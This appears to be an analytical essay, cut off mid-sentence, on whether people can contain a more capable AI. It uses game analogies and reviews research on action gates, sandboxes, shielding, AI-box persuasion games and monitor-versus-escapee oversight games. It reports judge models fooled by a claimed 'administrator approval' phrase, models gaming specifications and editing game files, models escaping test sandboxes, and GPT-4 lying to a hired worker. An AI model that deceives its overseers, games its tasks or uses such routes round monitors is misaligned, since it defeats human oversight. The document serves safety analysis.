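Some rules make skill irrelevant to the result. For example, in a counting game that Engels and colleagues gave to language models, players add between 1 and 4 each turn, and anyone who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can be sure of saying 21.

A child who goes first can therefore beat a superintelligence every time by starting with 1 and then always adding 5 minus whatever the opponent has just added. If the opponent adds 3, for example, the child adds 2.

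A small change to the rules can change which player is able to force a win. Suppose players may add only 1, 2 or 3, and whoever says 21 loses. The numbers to reach are now 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and the player who goes second can reach all of them. A keeper who could choose both the rules and the order of play could win without being the better player.

The method depends on knowing every move the opponent can make. If the opponent finds a way to add 5 even once, the player who says 16 loses on the next turn.

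### Relaying moves between two grandmasters

A novice can also score half the points against two grandmasters without understanding any of the moves. Abramsky (2013), in *Semantics of Interaction*, uses Garry Kasparov and Nigel Short as the example. The novice plays White against Kasparov and Black against Short. Stanford's *CS64* (2022), a course on puzzles and games, sets out the procedure:

1. Wait for Short to move.
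2. Play Short's move against Kasparov.
3. Wait for Kasparov to reply.
4. Play Kasparov's reply against Short, and go back to the start.

Both boards now show the same game. If Kasparov wins, the novice loses to him and beats Short, and the reverse if Short wins. If they draw, the novice draws both games. In every case the novice scores one point from two games.

The illusionist Derren Brown used this relay trick on British television against nine strong players, including grandmasters. According to ChessBase's *The magical chess experiment* (2004), he paired eight of them and memorised the moves he had to carry across. He finished with four wins, three losses and two draws. The relay guarantees only a level score, so the four pairs must have given him exactly four points out of eight, and his overall lead came from beating the ninth player, whom he supposedly played unaided. ChessBase treats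 that win with suspicion, since Brown admitted to being a very poor player. A reader reported that one chess player believed somebody was telling Brown the moves.

The novice's power comes partly from controlling the order of play. In Abramsky's formal version, only the person relaying the moves can switch from one board to the other. He asks whether the trick would still work with a second game against Short, again with the novice as Black. The original two games would still produce one point, but Short could play differently on the extra board, and the novice would have no grandmaster's replies to copy there. The guarantee falls from one point in two games to one in three. If there were no clock, an extra game as White against Kasparov would do no harm, because the novice could never start it.

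The grandmasters may also discover the trick. ChessBase repeats a story about Alexander Alekhine and Efim Bogoljubov, who each accepted the same weak player's challenge to a game by post for money. They were friends, and when they met they realised they were playing each other.

The grandmasters can't defeat the trick just by discovering it, because two identical games always give the novice one point in total, whatever moves the grandmasters agree to play. They need to use something other than the moves, such as the clock. The novice takes a few seconds to carry each move across, and so slowly falls behind on time. If the grandmasters collude, Short can stop moving until the novice's clock runs out in the game against Kasparov. Short can then finish his own game against a novice who no longer has Kasparov's moves to copy.

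A keeper might try something similar by having one AI criticise another's work and passing the criticisms back and forth. The chess trick works because a loss for one grandmaster is a win for the other. If two AI systems are both trying to escape, their goals aren't opposed, and a keeper who relays their messages may be helping them to cooperate. The trick also usually gives the novice one loss for every win, so it doesn't help a keeper who can't risk a single loss.

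### The angel and the trapper

The mathematician John Conway invented a game that is more like containment. An angel stands on an endless chessboard. On each turn it can jump to any open square that a chess king could reach in *k* moves or fewer, passing over blocked squares, where *k* is the angel's power. After each jump, a trapper, whom Conway called the devil, permanently blocks one square. The trapper wins if the angel can't move, and the angel wins if it can keep moving forever.

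An angel of power *k* can choose from up to (2*k* + 1)² − 1 squares, which is 8 at power 1 and 24 at power 2. The trapper can block only one square per turn, whatever the angel's power. But a trapper who knows the right strategy will always beat an angel of power 1, however well the angel plays.

András Máthé and Oddvar Kloster each proved in 2006 that an angel of power 2 can always escape. Máthé showed that if the angel can beat a restricted kind of trapper, it can beat any trapper. In his proof, the angel beats the restricted trapper by pretending that the whole left half of the board is blocked and running along the edge of the blocked squares, much as a person might get through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. Mathematicians took more than 20 years to find a winning strategy, but following Kloster's takes little intelligence.

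Further restrictions can give the win back to the trapper. An angel that may never move down the board loses, however far it can jump. An angel on a finite board loses too, because the trapper can block every square in turn. On an ordinary chessboard this takes at most 63 turns, and the trapper doesn't need to track the angel.

Conway's game suggests that a keeper should pay close attention to what each new tool lets the system reach. The trapper can beat an angel of power 1, but no amount of skill lets it beat one of power 2. A keeper may also not know whether its system has crossed such a threshold. Mathematicians knew that at every power either the angel or the trapper must have a winning strategy, but from the problem's publication in 1982 until 2006, they didn't know which player had it at power 2 or above.

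### Does any keeper have a guaranteed strategy?

A guaranteed strategy is a rule of play that secures a result against every opponent, however strong. A keeper who buries the computers in concrete and lets nobody near them may have such a strategy, but gets no work out of the system. To get useful work, the keeper needs a strategy that allows harmless actions.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out when this is possible. Ray considers a gate, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action takes effect. The gate must prevent every violation of a rule, whatever actions the agent proposes and in whatever order, and must never interfere with an agent that is following the rule.

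Ray proves that a gate can do both only if every violation happens at a definite step that the gate can detect from the actions so far. A daily limit on payments meets this test. If the limit is $500 and the agent has already sent $450 that day, the gate allows a payment of $40 and blocks one of $60. The agent's intelligence makes no difference, because the gate only has to total the payments and compare them with the limit.

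A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation fails the test. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. Allowing the payment can't be undone later, and blocking it may stop an agent that would have confirmed.

Many of the rules that matter most to a keeper depend on judgement. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to people who are not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but another model has to judge whether the text contains personal information, and that model makes mistakes. If it misses a fraction β of violations, and the agent makes *H* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

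1 − (1 − β)^*H*.

With a 1% miss rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 63%. An opponent can also raise the miss rate. Ray added a short phrase to harmful requests claiming that an administrator had approved them, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judging models.

A very strict judge brings the keeper back towards the concrete box. Ray adjusted 23 judging models so that each would miss no more than 5% of harmful requests, and the procedure set every one of them to block everything. This was largely because Ray had only 35 harmful examples to work with. But when Ray tried a less extreme gate on a working agent, it still blocked 78% of the agent's actions and lowered its success rate at its proper tasks from 25% to 18%, while reducing successful attacks from 45 in 949 runs to 4.

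Blocking an action also changed what the agent did next. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. A gate's record on a fixed list of actions therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will stop an agent that can try something else.

### Letting the system move, then taking the move back

A keeper can get a stronger guarantee by watching what an action does before deciding whether to keep its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of an agent's commands on a disposable layer over the real files and holds back any message to the network. It records which files the command read and changed, checks that record against a set of rules, and discards the changes if the command broke a rule.

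Suppose an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must not upload a confidential list of servers. Tether allows it to upload the report. The agent then copies the server list into the report. Tether allows that too, but marks the report as confidential. When the agent repeats the upload command, Tether blocks it. The mark follows the data no matter how many files the agent copies it through.

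Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A keeper can then prove, for example, that a set of rules prevents any network access after the agent has read a secret file, however many actions the agent takes. In tests on two sets of programming tasks, Tether blocked every attack it could track. It wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other.

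These are good results for a system that leaves the agent free to do most of its work. But the tests exclude attacks through programs that Tether doesn't track, such as databases and background services, although Tether can block all access to those. They also exclude attacks that break no rule about files, networks or permissions. For example, an agent may be able to write a program with a subtle and dangerous fault using only permitted steps. Sistla and colleagues also assume that the agent can't escape the sandbox.

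The method of *shielding* resembles the winning rule for counting to 21. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) treats safety as a game and works out in advance all the positions from which the safe side can always avoid a loss. The shield then allows every action that keeps play inside this winning region, whatever happens next. In the counting game, the numbers 1, 6, 11 and 16 make up the winning region. The shield can leave the agent a lot of freedom because it only has to rule out dangerous actions, not pick the best one.

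Someone still has to describe the game, and the guarantee holds only if the real environment fits the description. Large games are also hard to solve, because a situation with 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that methods that check every possibility run into this problem on tasks of realistic size. It says the most practical option is to use programs that check actions as they happen, but that their guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead.

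The disruption to useful work varies a great deal. In an experiment in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a shield blocked an average of 4.6 actions per harmless episode, but only 2.4 per episode with a planted malicious instruction. There were only 12 episodes of each kind. In a larger test with a scripted planner, shielding typically added two actions and one round of planning.

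A keeper can have a guaranteed strategy for enforcing some rules and still get useful work from the system. Payment limits, file permissions and bans on sending marked data are good candidates. No one has a comparable strategy for "do no harm", because a design or a piece of advice may cause harm through what it leads people to do later. Yudkowsky and Soares's Alice, who carries out instructions she doesn't fully understand, could follow every rule a gate enforces and still advance the AI's goals.

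### Luuk's model of intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a general argument for the keeper's side. Luuk divides what an AI can accomplish into three ingredients. Intelligence is skill at picking out ideas that will turn out to work. Knowledge is what the system can look up without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Control is the set of actions it can carry out. Each has a score between 0 and 1, and the system's competence is

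*IKC* + *KC* + *C*.

The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers following known procedures, and the third covers what a system can do through access alone. Suppose intelligence and knowledge are both 0.5 and control is 0.2. Competence is then 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35. Doubling intelligence raises it to 0.40, while doubling control raises it to 0.70.

This result comes from the choice of formula, since control appears in all three terms and intelligence in only one. Luuk presents the formula as a way of keeping track of the different routes to impact, not as a measured law. It does reflect part of what happened in the odds games and with Conway's angel, where a player's skill made little difference without the means to use it.

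Luuk then asks how much faster a more intelligent system can make discoveries. At each step, the system chooses an idea to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas would work, its chance of choosing a good one is

β + (1 − β)*r*.

Suppose a superintelligent agent has β = 0.9 and a regular agent has β = 0.1. If one idea in ten would work, their chances of finding a good idea are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligent agent finds good ideas 4.8 times as fast. If every idea would work, the two are equally fast. The advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it never exceeds 9, the ratio of their β values. Luuk concludes that the ratio of the two intelligence levels limits the speedup, however hard the problem is.

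To test this, Luuk simulated agents exploring 100 linked ideas, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. Testing an idea took the same time for every agent. There were six scenarios:

- In "connecting the dots", the agent already knew 70% of what there was to know, and there were no useless ideas to distract it.
- "Disaster waiting to happen" added three useless ideas for every real one.
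- In the digital scenario, the agent knew only 10% at the start and faced nine useless ideas for every real one.
- The physical scenario was similar, but each test took 100 times as long and the ideas depended on one another more.
- The other two scenarios added ten authorization points to the digital and physical cases. These were ideas that took much longer to test because the agent had to wait for permission. The wait multiplied the testing time by 20 in the digital case and by 5 in the physical one.

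The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries available to it, where 1 is the time for one digital test. The last column compares the superintelligent agent with one that chose almost entirely at random (β = 0.0009).

| Scenario | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speedup over regular agent | Speedup over near-random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
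| Connecting the dots | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 77.2 |
| Digital with authorization | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 | 82.4 |
| Physical with authorization | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 | 42.8 |

In the digital case, authorization points cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular agent from 8.6 to 2.8, and its advantage over the near-random agent from 77.2 to 18.0. Luuk explains that the superintelligent agent wastes very little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission takes up most of its time. It also works through the quick ideas first, then has to wait for permission to try the rest. Luuk recommends separating duties between people, requiring approval through physical devices and keeping important knowledge away from AI systems.

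In the physical scenarios with no authorization points, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, because it still had to run the tests. People may therefore have time to respond if an AI needs new laboratory results before it can do serious harm. Luuk accepts that this protection is much weaker when the AI can do everything on a computer.

### What the simulation leaves out

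The simulation measures how long an agent takes, and the agents make roughly the same discoveries in every scenario. Authorization points delay the agents without stopping any of them. For example, if a digital test takes one minute, the ten authorization points delay the superintelligent agent by 41 minutes on average. The delay helps a keeper only if somebody notices the danger and acts in time.

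A smaller speedup is also different from a longer delay. In the digital case, authorization adds 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and 56 to the regular agent's, but the speedup falls from 8.6 to 2.8 because the superintelligent agent was so fast to begin with. A keeper who wants to know whether staff will have time to respond should look at the 51.5 units the superintelligent agent still needs, not at the change in speedup.

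The limit of 9 depends on the generous assumption that the weaker agent picks the best available idea at least 10% of the time, even on the hardest problem. In chess, an amateur may find the best move that often in ordinary positions but almost never in the positions that decide games against Stockfish. If β for the weaker agent falls to 0.0009, the limit rises to 1,000. If β falls to zero, the limit depends entirely on how rare good ideas are.

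Luuk's definition also leaves out much of what people fear from a superintelligent system. An agent in the simulation can choose ideas well, but it can't think of one that isn't on the list, learn about several ideas from one test, or find a quicker way to test them. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could shorten later tests and calls the fixed testing time the model's strongest assumption.

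Separating intelligence from control causes a similar difficulty. Luuk classifies hacking and coercion as ways of gaining control, which is reasonable. But if a more intelligent system is better at gaining control, limiting its control at the start doesn't determine how much it will have later. Luuk also advises developers to limit models to giving advice by default, but a model could still gain control through Alice.

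Luuk discusses the objection that every complex system has a flaw and that a superintelligent AI will find it. Luuk concedes that if this were true, restricting control would ultimately be futile and only alignment would be left. Luuk replies that the AI would also need the information and tools to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on the particular defences. The reply is fair, but the simulation provides no evidence for it, because its authorization points have no flaws and no agent can get past one without waiting.

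## Does the contained system have to stay on the board?

Stockfish receives a position and returns a legal move, and it has no other way to affect the game. A person at a real chessboard can also move a piece while the opponent is out of the room, distract the opponent, bribe the arbiter or tamper with the clock. The main reply to the idea that the keeper controls the board is that a general AI would have similar options, because it acts in a world whose rules nobody has fully written down. The AI and its keeper may then be competing over the rules themselves.

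Even a game as simple as noughts and crosses runs on a physical computer. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical AI player that uses the computer's transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face.

Some moves of this kind would be hard to block even if the keeper saw them being prepared. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't and can use them in plans that people wouldn't recognise in advance as workable. For example, a jailer in the year 1000 who wanted to stop two prisoners plotting might lock them in separate towers but let each keep a walkie-talkie, because he wouldn't know that the devices let them talk to each other.

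This could undo the keeper's advantage in three ways, and the evidence for them differs a lot. The machinery may allow things that the written rules forbid. The system may persuade the keeper to let it out. Or the keeper may loosen the rules on purpose to get useful work done.

### Written rules and enforced rules

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way* that only the rules designers build in can bind an AI agent. They collected 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. Agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated room exploited errors in its physics, and kept finding new tricks after researchers had fixed an earlier one. Agents training to fight battles in StarCraft II learned to hand their armies to the game's built-in AI. A search for an oscillator circuit, run on real hardware and published in 2002, produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from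 nearby computers.

The receiver makes Arbital's radio a little more plausible, although it sent no signals and the experiment let the search control the wiring directly. The collection can't show how common such behaviour is, because Dharna and colleagues chose cases that were surprising. Most of these agents also had no concept of rules, and they tried a huge number of actions and kept whatever scored well.

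Some language models have broken rules they could read. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues reported that AI agents told to win at chess sometimes altered the game instead of playing it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) cite this result and measure how often models do similar things in eight other settings. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. Every model they tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time.

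They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning. The trained model cheated more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or giving them a way to give up, reduced the cheating but didn't end it. They deliberately made cheating easy, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But the general pattern has continued. Gold (2026) says in the CNN report *What went wrong* that the leading models recently tested by the UK's AI Security Institute all tried to cheat at least occasionally.

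Instructions make a large difference to how models respond to a losing position. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a lost position at noughts and crosses to three models and asked what they would do next. The opponent could complete either of two diagonals, and the model could block only one. With no instructions, or only an instruction to win, the models nearly always chose a legal move. When Malmqvist told them that they always find a creative way to win, about three quarters of their answers proposed editing the game's files. When he told them never to consider a losing move, more than half of their answers proposed quitting.

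Malmqvist's test did not carry out the actions the models proposed, and its prompt listed editing files as an available action, so it is debatable whether the models proposed to break any rule. The test does suggest that a system's willingness to leave the board depends heavily on what it is trying to achieve, and skill at the game is a poor guide to that.

Real test environments have failed too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet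 access, but they did have it.

Only OpenAI's models had to defeat a barrier to get online. In Anthropic's tests, the company and its contractor had misunderstood each other and left internet access open, so those incidents are better evidence of human error than of a gap in skill. According to both companies, the models were mostly trying to complete the tests they had been given or cheat at them, so a system can escape containment without having escape as its goal.

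The Anthropic incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A keeper who looked at a few hundred runs would probably have seen nothing wrong, but a company that does this many tests should expect rare events.

Of the three ways the keeper might lose control of the board, this one has the best evidence. A keeper should treat every move the hardware and software allow as available to the system, even if the instructions forbid it. Several of these cases show that competent people can fail to notice a gap in an enclosure, though none shows that every enclosure has one.

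### Talking the keeper round

Even a sandbox with no technical flaws usually has somebody who can open it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could persuade such a person to let it out. He played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they typed messages to each other for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, $10 if he hadn't released the AI by the end, and the second, David McFadzean, $20. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page about the tests, both gatekeepers released it.

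Yudkowsky has said he later played three more games for much larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Other people have played the game too. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one player's account of being persuaded. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and proposes changes to Yudkowsky's rules.

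These results show that a sensible person can be persuaded to open the box. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen, because there have been few games and the players chose to take part. Somebody who could persuade only half of all gatekeepers would still win two games in a row a quarter of the time.

Yudkowsky's rule that neither side may reveal what was said is a bigger problem, because outsiders can't judge whether the winning arguments would work on a real keeper. An AI player might tell the gatekeeper that losing would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, an argument that works only if the gatekeeper knows it is a game. Yudkowsky's written protocol doesn't let the AI player use real-world considerations, but he wrote it after the first two tests, in which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time.

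The rules also differ from real containment in ways that favour each side. A gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours, while a real keeper could end the conversation, ask colleagues or think about it overnight. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars and perhaps some pride, but a real keeper might lose far more. On the other hand, the AI player is only human, can't offer real bribes, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to the release, whereas a real system could trick someone into releasing it by accident.

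There is some evidence that models can deceive people to get past an obstacle. Dharna and colleagues describe a safety test in which GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Researchers had suggested hiring someone and relayed the messages, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself.

A keeper can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve a release and excluding anyone who talks to the system from that decision. This protects against the system asking people to release it, but much less against it misleading Alice, whose job is to carry out the AI's instructions. The system would only have to persuade her that a design is safe, and she may have no good way to check.

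### Why useful work opens the box

Gold reports that OpenAI's test environment had never been completely cut off. The company had given the models limited network access so that they could install software for their tasks. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told CNN that companies should isolate such tests more thoroughly, even if engineers have to fly to a data centre to plug in to its network. She also wanted a way to turn off a model's network access by hand. Both measures would take time, especially for a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

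Companies also remove some of a model's safeguards during tests to measure everything it can do. They then depend more on the sandbox, while the tests give the model reasons to probe it.

Each new tool or connection adds another place where the keeper may have made a mistake. Suppose each connection independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the system can find and use. Even if the keeper and the system stay equally skilled as before, the chance of at least one such flaw rises from about 10% with ten connections to about 40% with 50.

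The pressure to add connections also grows with the system's ability, because keeping a model offline wastes far more if it could run a laboratory than if it is mediocre. So does the pressure to check less. If a system can do a week's work in an hour, staff who take a week to review each result give up most of the speed they wanted from it. The keeper is therefore most tempted to loosen the rules when the gap in skill is largest.

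The trade-off therefore makes the contest more even. In chess at queen odds, the weaker player never has a reason to return the queen, but a keeper often has a reason to give up some of the advantage that containment provides. Competitors who accept more risk may add to the pressure to do so.

But a model can become more useful without becoming more exposed. Staff can copy software packages onto a disk and carry them into the sandbox, which gives the model most of what a network connection would. After the July incident, OpenAI said that it was building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access further. Such measures let a keeper get more work from the model for the same risk. The keeper must still choose between usefulness and containment for some valuable tasks, such as negotiating with customers or operating equipment, because they require acting on the outside world.

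The argument from usefulness requires only that keepers prefer a weaker enclosure to a less productive system, so it can hold even if AI can't beat every enclosure. Many companies seem likely to have this preference, though people can change it with laws or internal rules, which can't change a gap in skill.

### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containment has an unavoidable limit, because no checker can correctly judge whether every program will harm people. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program and then harms people if that program finishes. A checker that always judged HaltHarm correctly could also determine whether any given program will finish. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

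The proof is sound, but it is about a checker that has to judge *every* program, and a keeper doesn't need one. Nobody can write a program that always predicts whether other programs will halt, but a keeper can stop any program after an hour by cutting the power, without predicting what it would have done. Similarly, a computer with no network connection can't send an email, whichever program it is running.

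HaltHarm also needs a harmful action that it can carry out, so Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. A good enclosure is designed to make that assumption false. If no available operation can hurt anyone, HaltHarm's second step does nothing and the argument fails. But a useful system has to produce some output. If people act on what it writes, writing can be a harmful operation, and the keeper again has to judge what each answer would lead to.

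Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can prove some programs safe, such as those that schedule trains. They think this won't help with superintelligence, because a machine that can work on epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone could verify the box, which can be as simple as a daily payment limit even if the AI inside is complicated.

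Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction can be with the busy beaver problem, which asks which Turing machine of a given size writes the most symbols before it halts. When they wrote, there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem is still undecidable.

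The theorem does count against relying on a program to read any code the AI writes and certify it as harmless, because such a program must sometimes make mistakes or give no answer. Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent. Anyone trying to tell when a system has become too capable to contain will therefore have to rely on tests that can be wrong.

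### Limits, proofs and refusal

Defenders of containment can point out that some moves are impossible, however clever the player is. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill in the world, because some things, including the behaviour of a human brain, are only partly predictable. If that is right, no AI can calculate a sentence that is certain to make a particular employee let it out. But it might not need certainty, since salespeople and fraudsters succeed without being able to predict how anyone's brain will behave.

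Physical laws are more reassuring when they apply directly to the enclosure. No chemical reaction can turn lead into gold, so a jailer who wanted to stop an alchemist from making gold could safely give him any chemicals he liked. However, physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other metals in particle accelerators. The rule about chemistry was correct, but it didn't cover nuclear reactions. A keeper who relies on a physical limit has to know that it covers every escape route, which is easier to check for a thick concrete wall with no cables through it than for a busy data centre.

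The keeper can also make the interface so simple that people can prove what it does. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let an AI answer only yes or no, which would leave it little room for persuasion. However intelligent the system is, it can send at most 2^*k* different messages with *k* such answers. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one item from a list of about a million but far too few to carry a large program.

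The system might send extra information by varying how long it takes to answer, so the keeper would also have to release the answers at fixed times. The limit controls how much information gets out but not what people do with it, so a single yes can still be disastrous if the question was whether a reactor design is safe.

Mathematical proofs are a wider channel than chess moves and keep some of the same protection. A keeper can ask for a proof in a formal language and have a small program check every step. If the checker has no errors, a false theorem won't get through, even when nobody understands the argument. This would make some kinds of work much safer to accept, but it wouldn't help with a new drug or a business plan, because nobody can state exactly what would make either one correct.

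As with shielding, a proof about a sandbox holds only if the real sandbox matches the proof's description of it, and the circuit that became a radio receiver shows how the two can differ. A proof is still much better than blocking the attacks someone has thought of, because it covers every move within the description, including those nobody has imagined. The keeper still has to worry about whether the description is accurate, but that is a smaller problem, and people can study it before switching the system on.

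People who doubt that any of this would contain a superintelligence may prefer not to build one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that countries halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can continue without catastrophic risks. People would keep access to current, safe AI applications.

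Such an agreement would remove the temptation to loosen the rules for the most capable systems, because those systems would not exist. It would require other developers to stop too, and a way to detect any that didn't. The stopping point would also have to be low enough that keepers could still contain every system below it. Choosing that point requires an estimate of how quickly a keeper's chances of containing a system fall as the system gets stronger.

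## What happens to oversight when the gap is measured?

Engels and colleagues estimated this for AI systems that oversee other AI systems. They had language models play four oversight games and recorded how often the overseer (the "Guard") beat the side it oversaw (the "Houdini") at different gaps in ability.

Each of about 15 models played both roles and got a separate Elo score for each, since a model can be good at hiding things but poor at spotting them. The models' general ratings, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, run from 1103 for a small Llama 3.2 model to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o.

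For each game, Engels and colleagues plotted the Guard and Houdini scores against the general rating. They fitted each set of scores with the same kind of line as in the counting game, or a simpler one where the results showed no floor or ceiling. The slope is again the number of game points added by each point of general rating. If the Guard's line is above the Houdini's at the same general rating, the Guard has a head start.

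### The four games

In Mafia, five villagers are the Guards and one Mafia member is the Houdini. The villagers don't know who the Mafia member is. Each night the Mafia member secretly removes a villager, and each day all the players talk and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, who wins by surviving until only one villager remains. The Guards' and the Houdini's scores both rose with general ability, but the Guards' rose faster, so ability helped detection more than deception.

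In Debate, two debaters (the Houdinis) argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge (the Guard) decides who is right. On a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, the judges' scores rose with general ability while the debaters' scores stayed flat. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' scores to stay flat because debaters argue against each other. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, neither side improved much. A reader of their summary asked whether this makes debate only as good as the judge's own alignment and resistance to deception, and judging by these results, it seems to.

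In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changes a working program to give a wrong answer to one particular input. It wins only if the program still passes a set of hidden tests, the planted error works, and the Guard inspects the code without flagging it. The Guards started ahead, and even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. But as the models became more capable, the Houdinis improved sharply while the Guards barely improved, so the Guards' lead shrank.

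Wargames is a role-playing game about a fictional company whose AI, the Houdini, tries to escape while a monitoring system, the Guard, tries to stop it. Each month, both players submit five actions to a Narrator, played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which works out what happens. After five months, the Narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part. Models with greater general ability scored higher as Guards but hardly any higher as Houdinis. Engels and colleagues tried to make the Houdini's ability matter more, for example by telling the Narrator to be strict, but this changed little. Strong and weak Houdinis used much the same mix of strategies, which may be why the strong ones didn't win more.

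### Three results close to chess

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to calculate how often a Guard would successfully oversee a Houdini 400 general points above it. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which the Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, that model oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the Houdini. The success rates are for the number of links that works best.

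At a gap of 400 points, the Guard would succeed 9.1% of the time in an even game, where both roles have the same line with a slope of 1. The Elo formula gives the weaker chess player the same figure at that gap. The last column of the table converts each success rate into the chess rating gap that would produce it.

| Game | Guard's line | Houdini's line | Guard's success at a 400-point gap | Equivalent gap in chess |
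|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | steeper | rising | 13.5% | 323 |
| Debate | rising | flat | 51.7% | none (Guard 12 points ahead) |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | steep | 10.0% | 382 |
| Wargames | rising | nearly flat | 9.4% | 394 |
| Even game | slope 1 | slope 1 | 9.1% | 400 |

Three of the four games give figures very close to 9.1%, but they reach them in different ways, so most of the similarity is coincidence. It is therefore weak evidence that chess is a good model of oversight.

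The Wargames figure is the strangest, since a stronger Houdini is hardly more dangerous than a weak one. If Houdini's line were completely flat, the Guard would have the same 9.4% chance even against a Houdini no more capable than itself, so the Guard must start about 394 points behind. A weak monitor loses this game to almost anyone. A better monitor would do much better, and in the games the models played, the Guard's success rate ranged from roughly 20% to 80% depending on the pair. Someone in charge of containment in this game should spend money on the monitor before worrying about how clever the AI is.

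In Backdoor Code the Guard starts ahead, but the Houdini's line is steep, so it overtakes the Guard as the gap grows. Suppose the head start is 200 points and the Houdini gains 1.455 points in the game for each general point. At a gap of 400, the Houdini has gained 582 points and leads by 382, so the Guard has a 10% chance of success. If the gap doubles to 800, that chance falls to about 0.4%. In Wargames with a flat line, doubling the gap would leave the Guard at 9.4%. Because the two success rates are similar at 400 points, a keeper who knew only those rates would think the games equally dangerous.

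Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though it is much higher than the other results. A weak judge gains almost nothing from listening to the debaters. The figure stays near 50% at larger gaps because the debaters' line is flat and the judge can always guess.

For Mafia, the 13.5% could mean that the Houdini starts ahead, or that its score rises almost point for point with general ability. Either way, the villagers could do better by ignoring the discussion and voting out whoever a fair lottery picks. If the game starts at night, four villagers and the Mafia member remain for the first vote, so the lottery finds the Mafia member one time in five. If it fails, two villagers and the Mafia member remain for the second vote, and the lottery succeeds one time in three. The villagers' chance is

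1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3) = 7/15,

or about 47%, however clever the Mafia member is. The lottery is a guaranteed strategy of a modest kind, and villagers who expect to do worse than 47% by reasoning about their opponent should use it. The fitted lines don't allow for this, because they describe how the models played and not how well anyone could play.

### When does difficulty grow with the gap?

The same method gives an exact answer for a keeper whose ability stays fixed. Let *D* be the gap in general ability, *h* the keeper's head start, and *m* the slope of the contained system's line. The contained system's lead in the game is then *mD* − *h*, and

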